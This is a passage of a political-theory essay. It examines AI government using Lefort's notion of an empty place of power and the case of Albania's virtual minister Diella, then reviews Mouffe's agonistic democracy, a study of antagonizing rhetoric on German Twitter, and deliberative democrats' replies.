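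Law raises the same problem. A designer might protect rights by adding them to the objective with a heavy weight. A large enough gain elsewhere would then outweigh any right, and the system would decide when it did. Lefort's 1980 essay "Politics and Human Rights" argues that Soviet dissidents acted politically even though they had no programme and did not seek office. They were asking for guarantees that limited power from outside, which the regime could not grant without becoming a different kind of regime. By that standard, an AI government needs courts that can stop it without its permission.

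Finally, an AI ruler might hide the rule of its owners. This would not strictly fill the place of power, since the owners would not claim to embody anyone and would say that nobody was ruling. Guilhot's suspicion that automatic systems make leaders stronger and harder to see fits this case better than the figure of the Egocrat. In a democracy people can see which mortals hold office, blame them and vote them out. Hidden owners would deprive people of this, and if the owners were exposed, people would discover that power had been a private instrument all along. Lefort saw that discovery as one of the conditions under which people would start longing for a single embodying ruler.

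Marchart describes another idea of Lefort's that applies to masks. Lefort thought that radio and television produce an "invisible ideology", a steady sense of familiarity in which everyone seems to be talking with everyone else and the difference between rulers and ruled fades. A government assistant that chats patiently with each citizen could have this effect more strongly than television debates did. It could also be better than queuing at a counter. Much would depend on whether complaints to the assistant reached anyone who could change the policy.

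### A ruler without a body

A defender of AI government could use Lefort's theory to argue for it. Lefort says that in a democracy power belongs to no one, and that only its mechanisms and the mortals who run them are visible. A published algorithm is only a mechanism. It has no royal blood, party or relatives to favor, and nobody will mistake it for the embodiment of the nation. On this view, a machine would keep the place of power emptier than any president could, because presidents are always tempted to believe that they are the people.

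The argument has some force against leaders who claim to embody a nation, but it depends on "empty" meaning that no person is there. Lefort means that nobody can keep the place and everybody may compete for it, and a permanent machine would shut out all the competitors. Lefort also took from Tocqueville the worry that power, once free of personal rule, appears to belong to nobody except the people in the abstract, and so threatens to become unlimited and take charge of every side of life. That worry applies directly to an impersonal ruler. Lefort also found the image of the machine alongside the image of the body in totalitarian thought, so getting rid of the body would still leave the image of the machine.

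A more modest version of the defence survives if it drops the claim that the AI rules. Rival parties could each publish an objective, with its weights and its list of options, and the AI would pursue the winner's objective until the next election, while courts and statisticians stayed independent. The AI would then be an instrument of whoever had won, and the place of power would be as empty as it is now. It might even be easier to see what voters were choosing, since parties now seldom say how much growth they would give up for equality.

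### Albania's Diella

The nearest thing to an AI in high office is Albania's Diella. It began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal, helping people obtain official documents. AKSHI, the government's information technology agency, developed it with Microsoft. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet, in charge of public procurement, and promised that tenders would be entirely free of corruption.

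Diella had less legal standing and fewer functions than a minister would. Albania's constitution allows only people eligible to sit in parliament to become ministers, and the presidential decree on the new government made Rama himself responsible for creating and operating a virtual minister. When Diella was appointed, the assistant on the portal already existed, but Diella's role in tenders was still a plan. Rama said that decisions on tenders would move to the system step by step. The government did not explain how the system would judge bids or which officials would check it.

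On 18 September parliament watched a video in which Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress, defended the appointment. The script included the argument that the constitution refers to institutions and does not mention flesh and blood. Opposition members protested noisily, and 82 of the 140 members approved the government. The opposition Democratic Party called the appointment unconstitutional and said it would go to the Constitutional Court. Its leader, Sali Berisha, asked who would control Diella. In October Rama announced 83 more AI assistants, one for each Socialist member of parliament. In December AKSHI's director and her deputy were put under house arrest while anti-corruption prosecutors investigated suspected tender rigging at the agency.

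Diella does not fill Lefort's place of power. It serves at the pleasure of a prime minister whom voters can dismiss, and nobody has claimed that it knows what ends Albania should pursue. The worry about masks fits this case much better. Formal responsibility stayed with Rama, and technical control lay with an agency whose tenders came under investigation, but the public face was a minister that nobody could bribe. Berisha's question is therefore a good one, even though he had an obvious interest in asking it.

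Rama offered Diella as a cure for corruption, which leads people to see the state as a tool of private interests. Lefort thought this perception prepares people for a ruler above all division, and a minister without interests is a milder response to the same wish. That doesn't make the scheme sinister, since automated scoring could make bribery harder if the government published the criteria and losing bidders could appeal to a person with authority to reopen the tender. But with those rules in place, an ordinary official could sign the results, and making Diella a minister would add nothing.

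### Removing an AI from office

If Albanian voters want to remove Diella, they can elect another government, which can leave it out of the next cabinet. Removing an AI that chose policy for a whole country would be harder, and it isn't obvious what would count as removing it. Replacing the model with a newer one that had the same objective would change very little, much as replacing a finance minister with a quicker colleague from the same party does. Keeping the model but changing the weight its objective gives to growth could replace North's policy with South's. The regular contest Lefort describes would therefore have to be about the objective and who has the authority to set it.

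The right to remove the system would also be worthless without the means to govern afterwards. If an AI had run pensions, hospitals and taxes for fifteen years, few officials would remember how to run them, and an opposition party that kept a promise to switch it off would throw these services into chaos, even if the system did not resist. To keep the option open, a state would have to retain trained staff, run some services without the system from time to time, and make sure that a second supplier could take over. These measures look wasteful in years when nothing goes wrong, so a government judged on efficiency would be tempted to cut them.

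The legal default also matters. If the AI governs until parliament votes to remove it, a divided parliament keeps it in place by doing nothing. If its mandate lapses unless parliament renews it, its supporters have to win the argument again each time. Under the second rule, though, a deadlock could end the mandate at a bad moment, which is another reason to keep people who can run the services.

None of this helps if nobody wants a contest. In the interview with La Vie des idées, Lefort said he feared a power that "puts society to sleep" and reforms schools or courts while the people concerned stay passive. An AI that governed well would keep people passive more reliably than one that governed badly. Even if citizens were content with the results, Lefort's theory implies that they would lose the organizations and habits of opposition they would need if the results got worse, and a country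 can't rebuild those in the few weeks before a vote.

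## Mouffe's case that conflict cannot be removed from politics

Chantal Mouffe shares Lefort's fear of a passive society and argues that a democracy will always need opposition, because no discussion, however fair, can produce an agreement that leaves nothing and nobody out. In her essay collection *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she accepts Lefort's view that a democracy has no final guarantee of who is right, but adds that modern democracy joins two traditions that are not fully compatible, the liberal tradition of the rule of law and individual rights and the democratic tradition of equality and rule by the people. They conflict when a majority votes to restrict a right, or when a right prevents a majority from getting its way. Politicians can strike new balances between the two traditions, but she thinks none will be final.

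Her paper "Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism", from the same year, uses this to argue against the deliberative democrats, who hope that free and equal reasoning can produce an agreement deeper than a truce.

### The argument in steps

Mouffe spreads the argument over the whole paper, but it comes down to six steps.

1. Citizens of a modern democracy hold conflicting values, and no reasoning can rank those values for everyone. Her ground is Max Weber's account of a "disenchanted" world, which no longer has a single source of meaning. She thinks democracies differ from older societies because they treat the resulting conflicts as legitimate.

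2. No procedure for handling those conflicts is neutral. Here she relies on the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that people cannot communicate merely by agreeing on definitions, because they must also agree in how they apply them. By the same reasoning, a rule that everyone deserves a fair hearing works only among people who already share a sense of what a hearing is and when a speaker has said enough. They get that sense from a shared "form of life", and it brings ethical commitments with it.

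3. Every "us" needs a "them". Politics creates groups, and a group can say who it is only by marking itself off from others. Most such differences are harmless, but any of them can harden into a relation between friend and enemy.

4. Every social order is a hegemony, meaning that power holds it in place and that it has come to look natural. Mouffe takes this from *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985), which she wrote with Ernesto Laclau. They argued that power shapes what groups are, as well as deciding quarrels between groups that already exist. Since people could have arranged things differently, each order shuts out some alternative.

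5. A consensus without exclusion is therefore impossible in principle. Habermas admits that people will never fully set aside their particular interests, but he treats this as a practical obstacle. Mouffe replies that the attachments and habits that seem to get in the way of an ideal discussion are also what make discussion possible. She borrows Wittgenstein's image of ice so smooth that conditions are ideal and nobody can walk.

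6. Democrats should therefore stop trying to remove power and conflict from politics, and look for forms of both that a democracy can live with.

The argument's weak point is the word "exclusion", which covers both options and people. If North outvotes South over growth, the country has excluded South's policy, but Southerners keep their votes, their newspapers and a chance of winning next time. The argument shows that every decision excludes options, which deliberative democrats could accept fairly easily, but not that every decision must exclude people. To show that, Mouffe needs the separate claim that some people reject the terms on which everyone else disagrees.

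Her claim that reason cannot settle political conflicts is also partly a matter of definition. In a later article, *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, she defines antagonism as conflict that has no rational solution. She grants that many conflicts are not antagonistic, but says that "properly political ones" are, because they require a choice that reason alone cannot make. By this definition, a dispute that experts resolve was never properly political. The substantive question is how many public disputes have no rational solution. The dispute between North and South clearly has none, but her argument gives no way to estimate how many others are like it.

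### The quarrel with Rawls and Habermas

Rawls sorts religious and moral doctrines into a private realm and expects agreement on justice in the public one. Habermas separates ethical questions, about the good life, from moral questions, which he thinks impartial discussion can answer. Mouffe attacks these boundaries with each man's criticism of the other. In 1995, Habermas objected that Rawls could not avoid disputed philosophy, because his idea of a "reasonable" person already includes a position on rationality and truth. Rawls answered that Habermas's procedure could not be purely procedural, because nobody can design a procedure without regard to its results. Mouffe thinks both objections succeed and concludes that neither man has found a part of politics immune to disagreement about values.

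Mouffe's best criticism of Rawls concerns his word "reasonable". He tries to satisfy only reasonable doctrines, those whose holders want to cooperate on fair terms as free and equal citizens. Mouffe points out that such people by definition already accept the basic principles of liberalism. It is then circular to say that all reasonable people can agree on liberal principles.

Mouffe would exclude the same opponents as Rawls, but she objects that he presents a political decision as a requirement of morality. In her view, the real reason for the exclusion is that a state cannot survive if its members recognize rival principles of legitimate rule. The difference matters because if the exclusion is treated as a moral requirement, nobody in particular has to answer for it. Mouffe insists that whoever closes a debate has chosen to exclude the other possibilities and must take responsibility for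 that choice.

Mouffe is less fair when she describes the society Rawls hopes for. She portrays it as a place without politics, where anybody who still objects must be irrational and faces coercion. But she also reports that he concedes full agreement may never come and that several liberal conceptions of justice would probably compete. In his 1997 essay, Rawls allows citizens who lose a vote to go on arguing. Her objection is stronger against his wish to fix the content of basic rights once and for all, because she thinks citizens should be fighting over what liberty and equality mean.

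### What she keeps from Schmitt

Mouffe accepts Schmitt's complaint that liberals evade politics by turning it into economics or ethics. She applies it to both models of democracy she opposes, since the aggregative model treats politics as a market and the deliberative model treats it as a branch of morality. She also agrees with him that a democracy must draw a line between its members and everyone else, because people cannot exercise rights without a defined body of members.

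Schmitt inferred that liberalism and democracy cancel each other out, so a regime combining them cannot last. Mouffe thinks the tension between them is useful. If long-settled foreigners demand the vote in the name of human rights, for example, they use the liberal tradition to challenge the boundary that defines the people, yet the vote they want would be worthless without such a boundary. Each tradition prevents the other from being fully realized, so nobody gets perfect liberty or perfect equality, but Mouffe thinks people can have some of both only because of this mutual limit.

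She also denies that antagonism must always set friend against enemy. In *Agonistics* (2013) she admits that theorists who consider antagonism permanent usually end up defending an authoritarian order as the only protection against civil war. This is why most democratic theorists feel obliged to claim that political conflicts have rational solutions. To avoid both conclusions, she has to show that people can remain opposed without wanting to destroy each other.

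### Turning enemies into adversaries

Mouffe uses "the political" for the antagonism that is always possible between people, in any area of life, and "politics" for the practices and institutions that try to create order despite it. An election, for example, lets two hostile camps compete for votes without ending their hostility.

Antagonism in the narrower sense is a struggle between enemies, who deny each other's legitimacy, while agonism is a struggle between adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. In *The Democratic Paradox*, Mouffe calls adversaries "friendly enemies" because they share a common space but want to organize it differently. She distinguishes them from the competitors of liberal theory, such as the parties in Downs's model, either of which could win without changing much. An adversary wants to change the balance of power on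 which the present order rests.

Mouffe calls the common ground that adversaries share a conflictual consensus. They are loyal to liberty and equality but permanently disagree about what these require. She gives social democrats, neoliberals, liberal conservatives and radical democrats as examples, each with their own version of the common good. A social democrat may think equality requires a tax on inherited wealth, while a neoliberal may think the same tax violates liberty. Both are still loyal to liberty and equality, and they need not reach agreement however long they discuss the tax.

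Adversaries can compromise, but Mouffe regards a compromise as a temporary respite in a continuing confrontation. Policy C, the compromise between North and South, would be such a respite, since each region could campaign for its own programme the next day. It would not show that the regions had found the correct weight for growth.

People can also change sides, which Mouffe describes as closer to conversion than to rational persuasion. She compares it with Thomas Kuhn's claim about scientists who adopt a new paradigm, a framework that changes which questions and evidence seem important. Someone who moves from neoliberalism to socialism changes whom she sees as "us" as well as what she believes. This is plausible for commitments that organize a life, but it fits less well when voters change their minds about only one measure, such as a smoking ban. Wittgenstein, whom Mouffe quotes on this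 point, said that he would give an opponent reasons, but asked how far they would go.

Mouffe thinks that people become loyal to democracy by taking part in practices that make them citizens, rather than by being persuaded by arguments, and that passions sustain this loyalty. Her later article explains that by passions she means the feelings people share when they come to see themselves as a "we", not private emotions. The two models she opposes overlook these feelings because one explains political behaviour by interests and the other by moral reasons. She wants democrats to offer parties and causes that are different enough for people to identify with, rather than try to remove passions from public life. Otherwise, she expects people to become apathetic or to seek identity in forms that elections cannot manage, such as religious and ethnic fundamentalism. She blames consensus politics for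 part of the rise of the populist right.

### Her difference from other agonists

Mouffe traces the disagreement among agonists to two ideas of the political. Some see it as a space of freedom and common action, while others, including her, see it as a place of conflict. In a footnote to the 2000 paper, she applies this distinction to William Connolly and Bonnie Honig, whose work draws on Nietzsche and Hannah Arendt. She thinks their theories leave open the possibility that politics could, under some conditions, become fully congruent with ethics. Under those conditions, citizens who had learned enough generosity toward people unlike themselves might still contest everything without being enemies. Mouffe says she does not share this optimism, because she thinks antagonism can be tamed but never eliminated.

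The footnote gives no passage from Connolly or Honig to support the charge. In *The Democratic Paradox*, Mouffe also says that her approach and Connolly's "converge on many important points", and that they mainly study different paradoxes. The disagreement still matters in practice. If a better ethos could dissolve enmity, a democracy could put its effort into education and civility. Otherwise, it must also decide what to do about the enemies who remain.

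### Who has left the common ground?

Mouffe accepts that consequence. In her later article she writes that the category of enemy still applies to those who reject the conflictual consensus and so cannot take part in the agonistic struggle. She adds that democrats cannot avoid the question of where pluralism ends.

Mouffe's theory makes that question unusually hard to answer. On her account, liberty and equality exist only through conflicting interpretations, so nobody has a neutral statement of them that could be used to check whether a party accepts them. A party that wants to abolish the courts' power to strike down laws may say that it interprets equality as the equal power of voters, while its opponents say that it has rejected liberty. Whoever has the authority to decide, whether a government, a court or a majority, belongs to the order that the party is challenging, and by her own argument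 cannot be neutral. A governing party will be tempted to treat disagreement with its version of equality as disloyalty to equality itself.

Mouffe could reply that every theory faces this difficulty and that she at least admits it. Rawls's exclusion of unreasonable doctrines also needs somebody to apply it. Her version has the advantage that citizens may reopen the decision, since they know that people made it for political reasons. The drawback is that an excluded group can say, with some justification, that it merely lost a struggle for power. Deliberative democrats go further and object that her common ground is already the kind of agreement she calls impossible.

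Jones (2014), in *Chantal Mouffe's Agonistic Project*, reports that in a 2011 lecture at the University of Kent Mouffe suggested excluding individuals and groups who do not accept liberty and equality. He could not tell whether she meant that they should remain full citizens but their views should have no place in public decisions, or that they should lose rights as well. The second would be far more severe. A parliament that refuses to debate a return to hereditary rule does monarchists little harm, but taking away their vote would leave them subject to a state in which they have no voice. Jones found nothing in Mouffe's academic writing up to then that settled which she meant.

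Jones suggests that a democracy need not require everyone to accept the principles. Amish and Mennonite communities in America live largely apart from the political community without endangering it, and he would let a state act only if such groups grew large enough to undermine the state's stability. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied a similar idea to a more hostile group in 2017, when it found that the far-right NPD aimed to destroy the democratic order but refused to ban it because the party was too weak to succeed. This kind of test protects harmless dissenters, but it also means that a state acts against a movement only once many citizens support it, when a ban would shut out a large part of the people.

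Some groups fit on neither side of the line. Jones cites the political theorist Monique Deveaux on ethnic groups whose only goal is secession. Secessionists may sincerely believe in liberty and equality but want to practise them in a different state, so a test of values would count them as adversaries even though they want to leave the common space. Jones also mentions communities that accept both principles only if certain subjects stay closed to discussion.

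Another problem is how people become adversaries in the first place. Jones compares politics to chess, where two players with opposed ideas of good play still accept the same rules. Before they can play, each must want to play, accept the opponent's right to sit down, and be prepared to lose. Jones thinks Mouffe does not adequately explain what would bring enemies to that point. Her model promises most in deeply divided countries, which are also the least likely to adopt it. She answers that institutions and passions achieve what argument cannot. This may be right, but it explains how a working democracy keeps opponents as adversaries more clearly than how a divided country would turn enemies into adversaries.

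### Measuring antagonism on German Twitter

In *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, Pournaki and Olbrich (2026) tried to find out how often people treat political opponents as enemies. They collected about 17.7 million German-language tweets on the top five trending topics each day between April 2021 and July 2023. They counted a tweet as antagonizing if its author portrayed a person or group as an enemy or threat, or used contemptuous personal attacks such as insults and ridicule. They defined criticism as objecting to actions, policies or ideas without doing either.

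Pournaki and Olbrich each labelled the same 1,000 tweets by hand. They disagreed on about a quarter of them, mostly over where criticism began or ended, and settled these cases by discussion. A language model then classified the whole collection. It was fairly good at finding antagonizing tweets but caught only 44 per cent of those they had labelled as criticism, so they used its average error on the hand-labelled tweets to correct the totals. The corrected figures have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points overall and up to 5 for each camp. They assigned accounts to camps based on who retweeted whom.

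| Tweets | Antagonizing | Criticizing |
|---|---|---|
| All trending topics | 32.7% | 21.1% |
| Left-leaning accounts | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Right-leaning accounts | 48.8% | 18.9% |
| Trending topics, four selected months | 32.5% | 20.2% |
| Random sample, same four months | 18.2% | 12.0% |

Trending topics concentrate the most heated debates, so the random sample is a better guide to ordinary use of the platform. Part of the gap between the camps may reflect who was in power. Opposition parties tend to be less civil, and a coalition with two left-leaning parties governed Germany for most of the period. The antagonizing share rose from 28 per cent between October 2021 and July 2022 to 37 per cent in the same months a year later. The rise was already visible in September 2022, before Elon Musk completed his purchase of the platform.

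Compared with tweets that did neither, criticism received 2.18 times as many retweets and antagonizing tweets 1.62 times as many. Among the most active retweeters, criticism also crossed between the camps more easily than antagonizing tweets, but these users shared so little from the other side that the comparison is shaky. Pournaki and Olbrich infer that attacks on an enemy serve to hold a camp together rather than to win anyone over. That fits the claim that an "us" needs a "them", but it does not show that every group needs a "them".

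The researchers state that they have not measured Mouffe's concepts. She treats antagonism as a possibility underlying human relations, which can be present even when nobody writes anything hostile. Their "criticism" is much narrower than her agonism, which may be furious as long as each side accepts the other's right to take part. Their category of antagonizing tweets is too broad for her purposes, because it includes mockery of a candidate by people who would not want to bar him from office. The figure of 32.7 per cent therefore does not measure how many tweets treated an opponent as an enemy in her sense.

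The lists of targets come closer to Mouffe's distinction. Left-leaning accounts antagonized the right-wing populist party AfD most, but it was not among the 20 targets they criticized most. They criticized Armin Laschet, the Christian Democrats' candidate for chancellor in 2021, more than anyone else, and antagonized him second most. They argued with Laschet as well as insulting him, whereas their attacks on the AfD were mostly contempt or alarm. Right-leaning accounts antagonized the Greens most and criticized them second most.

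Pournaki and Olbrich note that denying a party's legitimacy may be justified if the party wants to undermine democratic principles. If the AfD had rejected the conflictual consensus, Mouffe's theory would support the users who treated it as an enemy. If it was instead defending a harsh interpretation of liberty and equality, those users were refusing to recognize an adversary. Counting hostile words cannot show which description is right, and the users were parties to the dispute.

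## The reply from deliberative democrats

Deliberative democrats suggest telling an adversary from an enemy by hearing both out under fair rules. Some also argue that Mouffe depends on deliberation even while she attacks it. Others reply that neither Habermas nor Rawls held the view she attacks.

### What Habermas and Rawls expected

Mouffe accuses deliberative democrats of seeking a consensus that leaves nobody out. Vidiella (2013), in *Democracia*, answers that they treat such a consensus as a regulative idea, a standard for judging decisions that nobody expects to meet in full. Like Rawls, they leave many final decisions to a majority vote. Vidiella says they expect only that the losers will accept the result more readily if others have taken their arguments seriously.

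Engelken-Jorge (2010), in *“Pasiones”, identidades colectivas y deliberación*, points out that on Habermas's account everyday deliberation rarely ends in consensus. Somebody then has to make a decision that burdens some citizens more than others. Citizens accept these burdens partly out of solidarity with people they will never meet, so Habermas does give collective identity a role. Unlike Mouffe, he thinks a "we" can keep this solidarity and shed almost all its hostility to a "them".

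Engelken-Jorge also argues that Mouffe limits reason to strict inference, whereas Habermas's broader concept covers the informal giving and weighing of reasons. If reason is only strict inference, any dispute that can't be settled by proof looks like a contest of power. This is a good objection to Mouffe, because a jury that convicts on circumstantial evidence does not simply impose its will, even though it has proved nothing in a logician's sense.

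Yet Habermas did hold that only statutes which can win the assent of all citizens may claim legitimacy, as Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) quote him in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*. Mouffe criticised this ideal by comparing it to ice too smooth to walk on, but an ideal can still guide people even if nobody could live in it. A parliament, for example, can try to exclude fewer people without expecting to write a law that excludes no one.

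The reply works less well for Rawls. He expected religious and moral disagreement to last, but he hoped for an "overlapping consensus" on basic institutions, which each doctrine would support for its own moral reasons. He wanted more than a truce, which is likely to collapse when the balance of power shifts. In an example from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, Christian followers of John Locke, secular followers of Locke, Kantians and admirers of John Stuart Mill all support religious toleration on different grounds. Dryzek and Niemeyer observe that all four groups are kinds of liberal, and they think Mouffe is right to be sceptical of a pluralism that admits only people who already hold liberal principles.

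### Does Mouffe contradict herself?

In 2007 the political theorist Andrew Knops accused Mouffe of a performative contradiction, a statement that conflicts with the act of making it, as when someone says aloud that she is not speaking. Knops (2012) defended the charge against two critics in *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation*. Mouffe claims that a rational consensus including everyone is impossible in principle. She applies this claim to every society and offers reasons for it to any reader. Knops concludes that she is asking for the universal rational assent she calls impossible.

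The charge proves less than it seems to. Someone can say in English, without contradicting herself, that there is no language everybody understands. Mouffe can likewise give reasons in the hope of convincing many readers without supposing that she could convince them all. Knops follows Habermas in thinking that anyone who makes an assertion presupposes certain rules of free argument. Even if they are right, a speaker can think everyone ought to accept her statement without thinking that any political order could satisfy everyone.

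Knops's second argument starts from Mouffe's concession that people can reach partial agreements. Some of these must be less partial than others, he says, so a least partial agreement, one that includes everybody's interests, must be at least conceivable. This does not follow, because the least partial agreement people could reach might still leave someone out, just as the shortest member of a family still has some height.

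The philosopher Fuat Gürsözlü, one of the critics Knops was answering, defended Mouffe differently. He argued that she presents agonistic democracy as one more hegemony, so she can speak of shared principles within it without claiming that they bind everyone. He also accused Knops of trying to absorb agonism into deliberation. Knops replies that Gürsözlü never deals with the original contradiction. He is right, but the contradiction is weak enough to ignore. The larger problem with Gürsözlü's defence is that people outside this hegemony can ask why they should prefer it to another.

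### Finding out who has been left out

Knops makes a better case when he asks how anyone could recognize a hegemony. Laclau and Mouffe say that one exists when a particular outlook passes for a universal one. To show that this has happened, a critic has to find out whose outlook is missing and how it differs. In Knops's model, one person expects a certain response from another, gets a different one, and revises her picture of the other until her predictions come true. Suppose health officials believe a clinic open from nine to five suits everybody. When night-shift workers object, the officials learn both that these hours exclude some people and how to include them. Knops concludes that identifying a hegemony and building a more inclusive consensus are the same process.

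They are not quite the same, since the officials may understand the complaint perfectly and recognize the exclusion, but keep the hours because longer ones cost too much. Still, Knops is right that somebody has to test an accusation of hegemony, because otherwise anyone who loses a vote could make it with equal justification.

The same reasoning applies to the line between adversaries and enemies. When a state calls a party an enemy of democracy, it makes a claim about what the party wants, and the party should be able to contest that claim. Germany's constitutional court, for example, heard the NPD's defence before it ruled. On Mouffe's account such judges are not neutral, but they must listen and publish their reasons, so they are less likely to confuse disagreement with disloyalty than ministers who don't have to do either. This reply therefore shows that agonists need deliberation, but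 not that deliberation has to aim at consensus.

Eva Erman, another political theorist, argued in 2009 that people can recognize a conflict as a conflict only against norms they share. A landlord and a tenant who quarrel over a deposit, for example, both accept that a contract binds them. Without that, they would only be competing for the money. Mouffe can accept this argument for adversaries, since she already says they share a common space. It would damage her position more if it also covered enemies, because antagonism would then depend on a shared order instead of threatening every order. But two armies can fight over a valley when all they share is a wish to have it. Demirci (2026), in *Consensus and Agonism in Democratic Theory*, reads Erman as seeking a legitimate place for agonistic elements within deliberation, and her argument need only hold for adversaries to serve that purpose.

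### Why prefer a democratic hegemony?

If agonistic democracy is one hegemony among others, Mouffe needs to give a reason to prefer it to a fascist one, for example. Allyn Fives, the other critic Knops answers, called her theory relativist, because it has no standard independent of context, and "immoralist", because it offers no way to distinguish good political positions from bad ones. Vidiella says that Mouffe reduces validity to facticity. A law has facticity when officials enforce it and people obey, and validity when it deserves their obedience. If only power holds any political order in place, it is hard to say what validity adds to facticity.

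In *Agonism, Democracy, and the Moral Equality of Voice*, White (2022) distinguishes "imperializing" agonism from a "tempered" kind. He calls the version that Mouffe developed from Schmitt imperializing, and objects that its logic of friend and enemy can override democratic norms.

Mouffe can answer the comparison with fascism. She rejects differences that subordinate people, and she can say that a democratic hegemony lets the people it excludes organize and try to overturn it, while a fascist one imprisons them. Anyone who might one day be on the losing side can understand that reason. A convinced fascist won't accept it, but Knops's alternative would not persuade him either. Knops argues that nobody can challenge the freedom to question without exercising it, which may embarrass a fascist who is still arguing but would not stop one who has started arresting people.

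The objection is stronger in disputes among democrats. Mouffe's theory explains why a social democrat and a neoliberal should both be free to campaign over an inheritance tax, but it gives a listener little help choosing between them. If she says that large untaxed fortunes subordinate other people, she needs arguments about what subordination is, and her comparison of political change with conversion does not explain what would make one argument better than another. *Understanding democratic conflicts* (2024), which compares her theory with sociological theories of conflict, finds her account of conflict inadequate. Critics have found a real gap, but Mouffe could fill much of it by giving reasons a larger role, without conceding that reasons will end the dispute.

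### Agreeing on what is legitimate

Dryzek and Niemeyer try to keep both pluralism and consensus by placing them at different levels. People may disagree about values, beliefs and policies while agreeing on which values are legitimate, which beliefs are credible and which choices are at issue. They call this agreement meta-consensus.

Their first example is the Bloomfield Track, a road through a World Heritage rainforest in northern Australia. One group put the local community's need for access first and wanted to keep the road. Another put the environment first and wanted to close it. A third group also put the environment first but wanted to keep the road, because they believed tourism would spread concern for the forest.

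| What people may disagree about | Simple consensus | Meta-consensus | On the Bloomfield Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | The same values should come first | The other side's values are legitimate | All groups accept that the community and the forest both matter |
| Beliefs | A policy will have the same effects | The other side's beliefs are credible and relevant | Jurors took more seriously the disputed claim that an open road would bring further development |
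| Preferences | The same policy is best | The options, or the way to arrange them, are the same | Jurors came to see the choice as one between closing the road and keeping it open in some form |

A jury of twelve citizens discussed the road. At the start, none of the five options was the first choice of more than four jurors, but by the end seven favoured closure. Closure was at one end of the range of options, so the seven had not settled on a compromise, and the other five still disagreed.

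Agreement about how to arrange the options also guards against a well-known problem with voting. Suppose three groups of equal size rank options A, B and C. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the winner. This cycle cannot occur if everyone arranges the options along the same line, such as how much traffic each would let through, and likes an option less the farther it lies from their favourite. The middle option is then nobody's last choice, whereas in the cycle every option is somebody's last choice.

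This protects voters from a clever chairman, but it doesn't protect a minority from a majority. If people in North make up 70 per cent of voters and vote as a bloc, they will win every vote between A, B and C, even if the two regions agree completely on the list.

### AIDS policy in Colorado

The Bloomfield groups did not deny one another's values, so Dryzek and Niemeyer turn to a harder dispute. Colorado's government wanted advice on HIV and AIDS policy, and a mediator, Michael Hughes, ran monthly and later weekly meetings of 60 to 70 people. The participants included people with AIDS, gay activists, and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights. In 1992 Colorado's voters had passed a measure that barred state and local governments from explicitly protecting the civil rights of gay men and lesbians.

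Each side rejected the other's description of the problem. One gay activist refused to go on until the group addressed the need to treat AIDS as a matter of public health instead of morality. The Christians saw it as entirely a moral issue, because they thought people would otherwise keep endangering themselves. Everyone wanted less suffering and death from the start, but that did not end the impasse.

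After long confrontation, the two sides made progress when they realized that they would not change each other's values. They agreed in writing that where communities include "members with a range of moral perspectives", methods of prevention should suit that range. Their recommendations included moral education in schools, to which gay activists still objected, and sexually explicit material for the gay community, to which the Christians still objected. After they reached agreement, a discussion of whether being gay was a lifestyle choice threatened to escalate, and Hughes suggested that everyone go home.

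This is a single case, and the mediator wrote one of the accounts of it. The participants were also willing to keep coming to meetings, which many enemies are not. But the case shows that people can make policy together without first coming to respect one another, and Mouffe's account of turning enemies into adversaries leaves little room for that.

The agreement did not resolve the larger conflict. The Christians still believed that the state should deny legal protection to gay men and lesbians. Dryzek and Niemeyer nevertheless judge that the meta-consensus did not entail subordinating anyone, which is fair only if one considers HIV prevention alone. The United States Supreme Court struck down the 1992 measure in 1996.

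### How far this differs from conflictual consensus

Dryzek and Niemeyer claim that Mouffe already needs a meta-consensus on values, because she includes adversaries in it and excludes enemies. The two theories are closely similar, since in both people share something, still disagree about what to do, and exclude some positions. Dryzek and Niemeyer object that Mouffe leaves the shared part too vague to help people reach decisions. They add that agonists won't mind, because agonists see democracy as living together in open-ended conversation. This misdescribes Mouffe, who wants adversaries to win power and change the social order.

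The two accounts still differ over what people have to accept. Mouffe asks them to accept an opponent's right to defend ideas that they themselves fight "with vigour". Dryzek and Niemeyer ask them to accept that the opponent's values have a legitimate place in the decision, but not necessarily to respect the opponent. A social democrat could meet Mouffe's standard and still think that the wish to leave a fortune to one's children deserves no weight. The Colorado Christians could meet Dryzek and Niemeyer's standard while opposing equal rights, although by Mouffe's standard their loyalty to equality would be in doubt.

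Mouffe's consensus also has a wider scope. It covers a whole political community and has liberty and equality as its content, whereas a meta-consensus may cover a single issue and takes its content from the participants. A meta-consensus is therefore easier to reach, but people do not commit themselves to a democratic constitution by agreeing on HIV prevention.

In *Deliberative democracy in divided societies*, Dryzek proposes a power-sharing state with limited sovereignty for countries where whole populations deny each other's identity. Public debate would be more combative and take place at some distance from the state, so that people could argue about who they are without each argument deciding who controls the state. Here he comes close to Mouffe, because he wants to make room for conflict and does not expect debate to end it.

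### Who draws the boundary

Dryzek and Niemeyer admit that elites can manipulate a meta-consensus. When Australians debated becoming a republic, some citizens took part in a deliberative poll, answering a survey before and after discussing the question. Voters tended to agree on what the main issue was even before the discussion, and Dryzek and Niemeyer think politicians may have produced this agreement. Monarchists had joined republicans who wanted a directly elected president in attacking the proposed model as a "politician's republic", so voters ranked the options by how elitist they seemed. After deliberation, people ranked them mainly by whether they wanted a republic or a monarchy. Discussion helped in this case, but the earlier agreement shows how a shared framework can serve the people who promoted it.

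Their own test for beliefs shows how hard it is to draw the boundary neutrally. They would exclude any claim that rests only on science funded or carried out by partisans. On climate change, they say, this rules out sceptical studies funded by fossil-fuel companies and also the "consistently alarmist" work of the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group. Yet they would admit the claims of people who say that nearby pollution has made them ill, though these people also defend their own interests. They explain that the residents start from cases of disease, while the companies start from an interest and look for evidence. The distinction is sensible, but somebody has to apply it, and Worldwatch would surely have disputed its exclusion. Mouffe's demand that whoever draws such a line should take responsibility for it therefore applies to meta-consensus as much as to Rawls.

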